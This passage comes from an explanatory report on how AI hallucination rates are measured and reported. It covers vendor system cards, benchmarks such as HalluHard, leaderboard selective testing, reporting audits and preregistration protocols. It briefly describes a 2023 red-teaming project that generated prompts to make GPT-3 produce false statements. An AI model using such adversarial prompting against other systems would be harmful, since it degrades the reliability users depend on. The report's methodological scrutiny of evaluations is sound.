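| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5.1 by 34%, measured by the rate per response. But GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5, so the improvement over GPT-5 was only 21%.

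In 2026 OpenAI began testing models on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on these prompts the model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than those of GPT-5.4, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If the 23% means that false claims became 23% rarer, and errors are spread evenly, then about a quarter more claims per response would produce both results. Taken literally, though, the quoted phrase means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%. The share could rise that much only if it started at 81% or below, so GPT-5.4 would have been wrong on at least 19% of its claims, which is possible because the conversations were chosen for a model's failures.

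Choosing prompts this way can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, but not the same ones. If a tester collects the prompts on which Model A failed and gives them to both models, Model A may fail on nearly all of them and Model B on only one in ten. So if most of the flagged conversations came from the baseline model, the new model will look better than it is.

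OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company's latest card to report errors both per claim and per response, covers August updates to two models, Sol and Luna. OpenAI used three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checked the answers. Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Luna made more than 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets, so a single figure for Luna's improvement would depend on the mix of prompts.

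A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that Sol made only "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5. Both statements can be true because they concern different versions of Sol and different baselines.

OpenAI warns in the August card that these rates do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use, because it chose prompts on which hallucinations are most likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which returns to using only flagged conversations, repeats the warning. Like the July card, it also includes a useful second measure: whether the new model repeats the specific error the user reported.

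### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because older tests had become too easy. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford study of legal research tools. A second AI model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims.

The grader, also an AI model, looks up and reads each cited source, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. A true claim with the wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination, as it did in the Stanford study. Programmers rarely cite sources, so a programming answer instead fails if it contains an invented software package, function or installation command.

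| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The averages combine rates per claim for law, research and medicine with a rate per response for programming, so they have no simple meaning. For GPT-5.2 with search, the average of the three per-claim rates is 45.7%.

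Both averages are far above the 0.8% of claims that OpenAI reported for the same model. Much of the gap must come from the questions, since half of the research questions are based on papers with between 5 and 30 citations, which few ChatGPT users ever ask about. HalluHard also covers only claims with a citation and fails those whose citation does not support them, while OpenAI looked for factual errors. The error rate will probably be closer to OpenAI's when a student asks for a summary of the French Revolution, and closer to HalluHard's when a doctoral student asks for the detailed findings of little-known papers.

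Grading errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten responses about research. The AI grader agreed with them on 97% of verdicts about whether a source existed and 88% of verdicts about whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. Ten responses from one subject are weak evidence that the grader is reliable on law or medicine, but it would have to be wrong far more often to turn a rate near 1% into one near 40%.

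Hallucination rates also vary with reasoning settings and conversation length. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% with reasoning set to high, while Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every level tested. On questions that required citations, rates rose in later turns, apparently because the models built on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation as the requests became narrower. A test with only one question and one answer would not detect either change.

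### Is it unfair to test without search?

AA-Omniscience makes models answer from memory, but ChatGPT and similar products can search the web, and their developers train them to do so. A rate measured without search may therefore apply to a product that hardly anyone uses.

This objection is largely right for short factual questions. With search, GPT-5 answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there was little room to improve.

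Search helps less with harder questions. In Fan and colleagues' results, the best configuration with search still hallucinated on 30% of the test. On the research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the sources still did not support 29.5% of its claims, compared with 51.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers think GPT-5.2 did worse because it cites more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results, while Claude cites more encyclopaedias. Legal research tools had the same weakness.

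Search made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions or to Opus 4.5's on programming. It also changed which model had the lower average rate, from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.5.

A tester should publish a model's hallucination rates both with and without search. The rate with search is closer to what a ChatGPT user gets. The rate without it is relevant to a company that builds the model into software with no web access. It probably also indicates how well a model detects gaps in its knowledge, which it must do to decide when to search. Readers should compare models only under the same search condition. Fan and colleagues could not grade Google's Gemini 3 Pro with search because their grader could not open its links, so its 61.9% without search should not be compared with Opus 4.5's 30.2% with search.

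Other parts of the software around a model can change its score even more than search does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It does not measure hallucinations, but its maker, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two software setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With software that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations, the best score was 99.9%. At the lowest reasoning effort above none, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

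OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score and explained in a footnote that it had changed two settings "to better match real-world performance", which is a fair reason because customers can use those settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the headline score depended on the software. Both scores are correct, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds, clearly labeled, on its leaderboard. The same approach would work equally well for hallucination rates.

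### Summaries and Vectara's leaderboard

A model that summarises a document is given the facts, so it should make fewer errors than one answering from memory. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has long ranked models on this task. Models summarise a set of articles, and a detection program trained by the company checks each summary for consistency with its article. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* also lists how often each model produced an answer, so readers can notice if a model improves its position by refusing difficult articles.

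In November 2025 Vectara replaced the articles used for its hallucination leaderboard. Awadallah and Mendelevitch write in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* that the dataset grew from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700 and now includes longer and more complex texts. The company said that the old dataset had "served its purpose". According to AI CERTs, the best model on the new leaderboard had a hallucination rate of 3.3% on the day of release.

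The larger dataset makes small differences easier to detect. With 1,000 articles, a model measured at 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so it would be hard to distinguish from one at 1.5%. With 7,700 articles, the margin for a model measured at 3.3% is about 0.4 points.

But readers can't compare a rate from the old leaderboard with one from the new. A model tested on both could appear to get worse without having changed. Artificial Analysis gives the same warning about version 1.1 of its quiz, on which most models score lower because the easy questions are gone. If a vendor still quotes a rate from the easier version, the result is real, but a buyer needs to know the version and date to interpret it.

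The other weak point is the detector. *FaithBench* (2025), a study of AI-written summaries, compared several automatic detectors with human judgements. The best had a balanced accuracy of 62%, which is the average of the share of hallucinations it caught and the share of hallucination-free passages it accepted. Random guessing would score 50%. The study used only difficult cases, so detectors should do much better on ordinary summaries.

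On cases that hard, though, real improvements in a model would be difficult to see. At 62% balanced accuracy, the detector flags hallucinations only 24 percentage points more often than it flags sound passages. By Lee and colleagues' formula for grading errors, a ten-point fall in the true hallucination rate would therefore lower the reported rate by only 2.4 points.

### Asking the same question every day

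Most benchmarks record one answer to each question, but a chatbot can give a different answer the next time. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested for this by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed political topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

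Many of the answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. The common problems were outdated information and rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. The study's 22 questions are enough to show that such failures happen, but too few to estimate how common they are in general use.

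Even rare errors add up when people ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly. If a chatbot has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly each day, independently of other days, its chance of being right on all 70 days of a ten-week test is 0.99^70, or about 49%. If a health service put the chatbot on its website, about one patient in 100 would get the wrong answer to a question that the chatbot had passed in testing.

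Two models that score 95% on a one-try test can behave very differently when the questions are repeated. Model A might always answer the same 95% of questions correctly and always fail the rest, while Model B might have a 95% chance of being right each time it answers any question. If a question counts as passed only when all five tries are correct, Model A still scores 95%, but Model B falls to 77%. Asking Model B again will often expose a mistake because its answers will disagree, whereas Model A will repeat its errors. To tell the models apart, a tester has to ask each question several times and publish how often the answers changed.

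## What developers leave out when they report test results

Web search, reasoning settings and the software around a model can all change its hallucination rate, so readers need to know the test conditions to interpret the rate. Published AI test results rarely include these conditions. In June 2026 a coalition of researchers released an audit of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, some of which test for hallucination. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test.

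### How the audit works

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used existing results from Every Eval Ever rather than running their own tests. Batzner, Nelaturu and Stachura (2026) describe this public database as the first to store AI test results in one shared format. Programs add results to it by converting the output files of common testing software and copying scores from leaderboards, and organisations can also contribute results directly.

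The audit's software then matches names, because one source may call a model "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4". This produced 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The software checks whether the record for each combination includes the minimum settings.

For an ordinary test, developers need to report only two settings. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and the length limit caps how much it can write. The length limit was missing for 95.6% of the combinations and temperature for 93.9%. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools, developers also need to report the testing software, the test plan and the limits on the agent. The plan and the limits were missing for every agent test.

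This standard is lenient because a record could pass without stating the prompts, the grading instructions or whether the model could search the web. The EvalEval Coalition's website, *Evaluation Cards*, now asks developers for more information, including the reasoning budget, the version of the testing software and the number of attempts.

The standard may be too strict about temperature. Some reasoning models don't let testers set it, so a developer who leaves it blank may have had no setting to report.

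### Developers' reports and outsiders' reports

The database had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' included 0.0%. Both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks, so the gap can't come from developers choosing benchmarks that are harder to document.

The format of the reports may explain part of the difference. Outsiders often use standard testing software, which can save the settings in a file that the database can read. Developers tend to publish scores in system cards and announcements, where a setting may appear only in a footnote, as it did for OpenAI's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. If someone copies the score into the database without the footnote, the setting is left blank even though the developer disclosed it. The 0.0% figure shows that developers'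 settings do not reach the database, but it is weaker evidence that developers never published them. Independence alone doesn't produce a full report either, since the outsiders left out five-sixths of the settings.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party, usually someone other than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 383 of 401 models had results only from outsiders and 6 had results only from their developers. Developer-only results were more common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) than on safety benchmarks (0.8%). But with only one report, readers have no second score that might expose a mistake. OpenAI's hallucination tests on ChatGPT conversations will always have this problem, because nobody else has the prompts.

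Errors in matching names could make single reports look more common than they are. If two organisations use different names for a benchmark and the software fails to match them, it will count one benchmark as two, with one report each. When the researchers checked samples of 200 names, the software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If those errors are independent, it would identify both names of a benchmark correctly about 60% of the time. The true share of pairs with several reports would then be about 3% instead of 1.8%, and the conclusion would barely change.

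### How often reports disagree

The audit counts a disagreement when two scores differ by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a test marked out of 100. The paper gives two very different rates of disagreement because it uses two different totals. Scores disagreed in 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter, and in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 cases in which several organisations had scores on the same metric. The second rate is more useful for comparing two published scores, since the first total appears to include many pairs without comparable scores.

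Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, which are error rates of 15.3% and 1.1%. Depending on which score they saw, a buyer could believe that the model fails on one problem in seven or one in ninety.

Some disagreements between scores come from the testing software. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores on nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated conflicting scores for a single model and found that the testers had used different software.

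Other disagreements may not be real. On a 30-question test, two extra correct answers raise the score by almost seven points, enough to trigger the flag. The paper also lists Llama 3.2 as scoring 20.9% on MMLU-Pro in one report and 61.8% in another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

### What an empty field means

Reuel and colleagues also scored each benchmark's documentation on 28 fields, such as purpose, limitations and scoring method. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields.

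That figure mostly reflects how the audit collects information. It fills many of the fields from summary cards, which another program writes from a benchmark's published papers and data pages. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and those without scored 11%. Because most benchmarks had no card, the median score was almost certain to be about 11%, however well the benchmarks' makers had documented them.

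The database has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, so a reader could not find a plan for any of them there. This doesn't mean that nobody had preregistered a test. Some AI tests have been preregistered, including the Stanford test of legal research tools. The only other field that was always empty records whether a benchmark is still maintained, although this is easy to find out for many benchmarks. The audit covers published results and deliberately leaves out decisions made before a test. Reuel and colleagues list links to preregistration systems, such as the proposed PREP-Eval, as future work.

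The database is also missing some published results, and Reuel and colleagues warn that these probably differ systematically from the results it includes. Their percentages describe only this collection, which overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models.

### The 27 private versions before Llama 4

The audit checks published results for missing settings, so it can't detect results that developers never published. A developer could test many versions of a model, publish only the best score with every setting attached, and still get a perfect record in the audit.

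Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that the site let a few large developers test many versions of their models privately and choose which to release, without publishing the scores of the others. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

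Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these developers and enters its own models on the site. They disclosed this and said their study grew out of their experience entering models there. Cohere had an interest in the outcome, but the site's operator defended private testing in its reply and did not deny that it took place.

Testing many versions of a model lowers the best measured error rate even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a developer tests several versions on 1,000 questions each, and every version has a true hallucination rate of 5%. Luck will make some measured rates higher than 5% and others lower. If the versions' errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will on average be below 5%.

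| Versions tested | Lowest measured hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| 27 | 3.7% |

With 27 versions, the developer could truthfully publish a rate about a quarter below the real one. Drug companies could gain similarly by leaving some trials unpublished.

In practice the versions may really differ, and the winner may be the one that best suits the test. Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena's public leaderboard was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also added the downloadable version to its site and released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review.

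LMArena replied to Singh and colleagues that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, so a developer can't just report its highest score from testing. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that this misses the main problem, because a developer can release whichever version scored highest and not publish the other scores. He is right, because LMArena's rule ensures that the score belongs to the released model, but readers still don't know how many versions the developer tested.

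In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena announced that it would state that all developers may test multiple versions, and that it would mark models it had retired from the contests. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes.

New votes correct well for luck, because a version that won by chance tends to fall back towards its true rating. LMArena says this happens quickly. But a developer that tests exactly ten versions avoids the label, and in the table above, testing ten versions gives about three-quarters of the advantage of testing 27. New votes also can't correct for a version designed to please voters.

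Singh and colleagues had asked for stronger rules. They wanted the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score would help readers more than the limit would, because readers could see how many versions the developer had tried and how much the scores varied.

### Academic papers have gaps too

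Developers have a commercial reason to omit unflattering details, but academic researchers who don't sell the models also leave out basic information. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They used a language model to extract details from the abstracts and from the full text of about 4,800 papers.

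Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. The date matters because a company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Of 524 full texts about models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) stated whether the mode was on. In Fan and colleagues' test, turning it on alone nearly halved GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions.

These figures are better evidence of poor reporting than the blanks in the Evaluation Cards audit, because the extraction model read the papers themselves. It may still have missed some details, and the researchers lacked the resources to check all the papers by hand, but they compared its output with that of other language models on 150 papers.

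An earlier study by Ko and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found a similar pattern in 159 medical papers from leading journals. Of these papers, 96.9% named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% said whether the model had web access. A doctor reading a paper that didn't report web access could not tell whether its error rate applied to a chatbot with search.

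The missing dates also weakened Gringras and Salahshoor's own analysis. They used an index of AI capabilities to measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers, for most of which they had to estimate the test date. Among the 746 papers that stated the date, it was 3.52 points. Papers that state the date may be more careful in other ways, so neither figure is clearly right for the field.

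Authors often generalise beyond the model they tested. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models as a whole. If a paper tests a cheap model without search and concludes that "AI" invents references, a reader may apply that model's error rate to a much better product.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and want journals to enforce it. CONSORT, the checklist for drug trials, did little at journals that endorsed it without applying it, so enforcement would probably matter more than the exact items.

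### What guidance asks testers to disclose

Testers do not lack advice. Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on how to conduct and report AI evaluations.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers only tests of AI models for chemical and biological risks. It asks developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how well people do on the same test. The comparison with people would be useful for hallucination rates too. If 2% of an AI system's medical notes contain a serious error, a hospital needs to know whether such errors are less common in its doctors' own notes.

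The US standards agency, NIST, has broader draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, known as NIST AI 800-2. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the draft and had recently released it for public comment in February 2026, according to CAISI (2026). Canada's innovation department, ISED, describes its own advice as consistent with the NIST guidance. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks testers to disclose:

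- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents;
- what they measured and how, including the questions, the scoring method and, if an AI model did the grading, its version and prompt;
- the version of the tested model, its settings and the prompts;
- confidence intervals, known limitations and how far people checked the automated grading;
- any relationship with the model's developer.

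A tester who followed this advice would give readers most of what they need to interpret a hallucination rate. But the list does not include the number of versions tested before release. Meta could have disclosed everything on the list for its chosen Llama 4 version without mentioning the other versions it tested privately.

Canada and the United States belong to an international network of government bodies that test AI. The network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), covers automated tests but excludes the interpretation of results and the problems specific to testing agents. The Evaluation Cards audit found that agent tests were among the worst documented, so testers may need the most help with these tests.

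Experts have also tried to agree on a common set of practices. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that a group called Evals-Consensus published guidance after a public consultation and a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. The guidance covers how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, and individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it. Agreement among experts makes it harder for a developer to argue that no standard exists, as Pieces Technologies did about its severity ratings, but it does not oblige any developer to follow the standard.

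### When secrecy is justified

ISED advises disclosing as much as possible but accepts three reasons for withholding material. Some test sets contain dangerous information, such as instructions for making weapons. Details of successful attacks on a model could help criminals repeat them. Published questions may also end up in a later model's training data.

The first two reasons rarely apply to hallucination tests. Reporting that a model invents court cases, for example, doesn't help anyone build a weapon. But leaked test questions are a real problem.

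Even training on similar questions can raise a score a lot. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Publishing half the questions and keeping the other half private may therefore not be enough if the two halves are alike. ISED warns that developers can use published questions to generate new training material, and concludes that testers need to withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce this risk substantially.

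Testers can still publish a sample of the questions so that readers can judge how difficult and realistic they are. Testers can also compare each model's scores on the public and private questions, as Artificial Analysis did for its quiz.

A developer that keeps its test questions private prevents them from leaking onto the web, but its staff can still tune the model to do well on them. ISED suggests that impartial third parties hold private test sets and run the tests, which would guard against both leaks and tuning.

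If a test uses real conversations, publishing the prompts could also expose users' private information, but the developer can still show the prompts to an outside checker in confidence.

None of these reasons justifies withholding the settings that were missing from most of the audited records. A developer can publish the temperature, the length limit, the grading instructions, the counts of correct and wrong answers, and the number of versions it tested without revealing any private questions.

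A developer can also let outsiders check that it has not altered a private file of results. On the day of the test, it publishes the file's checksum, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later sees the file can recompute the checksum and compare the two. Every Eval Ever's format already has a field for the checksum.

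## Proposals to register AI evaluations in advance

To show that it chose the questions, the grader and the definition of an error before seeing the results, a developer has to deposit its plan before the test, as drug companies do for trials. A checksum published on the day of the test can show only that nobody has edited the results since. The Evaluation Cards audit found no links to plans deposited in advance, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, noted that AI research venues did not require them. Researchers have since proposed several ways to preregister AI tests.

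### PREP-Eval

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) set out a six-phase protocol for anyone who tests an AI system, though they think it will help small and medium-sized teams most. Evaluators complete the first three phases before they collect any data.

1. **Goals.** The evaluators write down why they are running the test, which system and version they will test, and what would count as success.
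2. **Design.** They choose a test method, the measures and the statistical analysis, and justify each choice.
3. **Plan.** They add a timeline and a list of resources, then deposit everything so far in a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** They try the test on a small scale, record any changes this leads to, and run it in full.
5. **Analysis.** They carry out the planned analysis, calculate the uncertainty and look into unexpected patterns.
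6. **Review.** They write a final report that explains every departure from the plan, and file it with the plan.

Evaluators may depart from their registered plan as long as they explain the departures. For example, the plan for *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), a preregistered study that did not use this protocol, promised that a lawyer would review the researchers' ratings of error severity. The paper discloses that two AI systems did the review instead, so readers who would trust a lawyer's review more can give the ratings less weight.

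Evaluators can publish the plan or show it only to a review board or another trusted outsider. Carro and colleagues prefer early feedback because it discourages people from running a test first and "registering" it afterwards. A reviewer may ask for a different sample or measure, so a team that has already finished the test risks having to repeat it.

One worked example from Carro and colleagues uses a 2023 project in which Casper and colleagues built a program to write prompts that would make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, say obviously untrue things. Carro and colleagues reconstructed a plan for the project from the published paper, with a target of raising the share of false completions from 30% to more than 70%. The result was 74%, but Casper's team had not publicly registered a plan, so readers can't tell whether anyone chose the 70% target before seeing that result.

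The reconstruction also shows gaps that a plan could have prevented. The 74% came from only 100 prompts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 83%, which includes rates below the target. Most of the prompts were about a few political topics, and the team had set no minimum for variety. When the team trained its classifier on ChatGPT's labels instead of people's, the reported share of false completions was 76%. But those completions tended to be toxic text or strings that looked like code, and they had no apparent tendency to be untrue. A plan that required people to check the grader's verdicts would have given readers a reason to distrust that 76%.

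Carro and colleagues advise against using the protocol for very urgent tests, pure exploration, or routine tests whose methods are settled. OpenAI has changed its sets of prompts between releases, so hallucination tests don't always have settled methods, even if a developer calls them routine. The larger gap is that PREP-Eval doesn't specify who would receive the registrations or check the final reports against them.

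### One experiment, 2,430 ways

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) measured how much a tester could gain by choosing the set-up after seeing the results. The experiments tested for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned beforehand to pull an estimate towards it. For example, people asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres usually guess a greater length than people asked whether it is longer than 500.

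Vaccaro tested language models for the same bias. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for extreme answers. A researcher could defend any of the resulting 2,430 set-ups. On her scale, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.

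A researcher could therefore truthfully report that three models from different companies all show human-like anchoring, or pick three that don't. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions, so not all of it should be treated as room for manipulation. But a reader who sees one result can't tell where it falls in the range.

A hallucination test involves many of the same choices, and Vaccaro's registration template covers most of them. Researchers must give the exact model version, the settings and the full text of every prompt. If a language model will grade the answers, they must also name its version and supply its instructions. They decide in advance how to treat refusals and unreadable answers, and they must report results for every model they planned to test.

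Researchers using the template also report their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried and which models they tested. Trying 12 prompts and registering the best is fine, but readers should know about the other 11. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) is a partial example. For two of its three invented sets of physical laws, the researchers registered one version of the test and then another with an extra paragraph in the prompt. The headline results come from the second version. Both versions are on record, so readers can see the change.

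### Registering a test for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their method on existing models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. This way, nobody outside an AI company could have tried the test on that model before registering it. The plan has to define "suitable" precisely enough for a stranger to tell whether a new release qualifies.

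To test this, they chose two tasks on which any positive finding would be false. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, although the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers counted a set-up as favourable to a dishonest researcher if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

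They ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models and filed their plan on 25 March 2026. Six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, which became the test model. Seven configurations had given a favourable result across the two tasks on GPT-5.4, the model released just before the plan, but six of those seven did not on Grok 4.20.

Across all the models, including five released later, configurations that were favourable for one model were not favourable for the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

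Luck alone could explain much of this. If a model picked a day at random for each of 100 pairs, it would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A configuration that reached 53% by luck on one model would then have about a 69% chance of failing on the next, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues found for the diaries. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that each model has its own exploitable quirks. It still supports the protocol, because a safeguard should remove lucky results.

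Committing in advance matters more than testing on a new model. In the published results, five combinations of task and configuration gave a favourable result on Grok 4.20, including the one that carried over. A researcher who waited for Grok 4.20 and then tried all 11 configurations could have reported any of those five.

Four of those five had not given a favourable result on GPT-5.4, so nobody working from the older model would have known to register them.

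The study also departed slightly from its own plan. GPT-5.4 came out shortly before the filing date and was not on the plan's list of existing models. The researchers added it and disclosed the change. Their published results suggest that leaving it out would have made the protocol look slightly better, because all five configurations that were favourable on the preceding model, GPT-5.3, failed on Grok 4.20.

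The wait is short for an outside tester, with a median of about ten days from August 2025 to May 2026. But the protocol offers less protection when a developer tests its own model, because the developer can use the model long before anyone else. The developer would have to file the plan before the model was ready to test, and outsiders would have to trust the developer about that date.

### Committing to a secret plan

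A developer may not want to publish its plan before the test, since the plan could reveal an unreleased product or the test questions. It can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the file and designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. After the test, the developer releases the plan, and anyone can check it against the hash.

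According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), such a commitment must be binding, so that the developer can't later present a different plan, and hiding, so that the code reveals nothing about the plan. A plain hash may fail to hide a predictable plan. A competitor who could guess everything except the target error rate could hash the plan with every plausible rate until the result matched the code. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

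PRML, a small open-source project, packages these steps for AI tests. Its software, falsify, records the measure, the target, a hash of the test data and a few other details, then hashes the whole record. An independent service can add a time stamp, and a sealed option publishes only the hash and the time. In the project's demonstration, the target is 85% accuracy and the model scores 93.4%. Someone then lowers the target in the file to 80%, and the software reports tampering even though the model would have passed either way.

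The project has also published a registered test of a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as AI-written. It fixed the targets on 11 October 2026 and reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them. PRML is still young. In the funding request *independent cryptographic review of prml*, its only developer asks for outside experts to check, among other things, whether a sealed commitment could be opened as a different plan, which would defeat the purpose of sealing it.

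A time-stamped hash proves only that a file existed by a certain time, so a developer could have run the test before registering the plan. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* anchored its hashes in Bitcoin's public ledger, but for three steps the time stamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. For those steps, only the researchers' own logs show that the plan came first. *LuthorSQL* (2026), which tests a model that writes database queries, relied on private files and its own records of the times. One of its plans first appears in those records together with the results. Both papers disclose these problems, but a less candid team could have left them out.

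A hash also can't show how many other plans the developer sealed. Suppose the developer seals ten, each with a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. The developer could then open that one and never mention the rest. Thomas and colleagues point to two existing safeguards: the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes every registration public after a set period. A register of sealed plans would similarly need to open every plan on a fixed date, whatever the result.

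Special hardware could link a registered plan to a particular run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a sealed area of a processor that runs the model, hashes its input and output, and signs both together with a time stamp. This would show which run produced the published answers, but not whether the developer had already tried the evaluation elsewhere.

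### A sample registration

The example below combines fields from these proposals. An imaginary company sells an assistant that answers customers' questions about their insurance policies and wants to advertise a hallucination rate below 1%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of the assistant's answers contain a hallucination. |
| Product | Version 4.2, with the model version, prompts and settings in the attached file. Policy search is on and web search is off. If the company changes any of these, the test starts again. |
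| Hallucination | A statement about cover, prices or deadlines that the customer's policy does not support, even if the assistant hedges it. |
| Main measure | Answers with at least one hallucination, divided by answers attempted. |
| Other measures | Abstentions as a share of all questions, and hallucinations per answer. |
| Questions | A random sample of real questions from the month after registration, one per customer. An outside tester draws and keeps them. |
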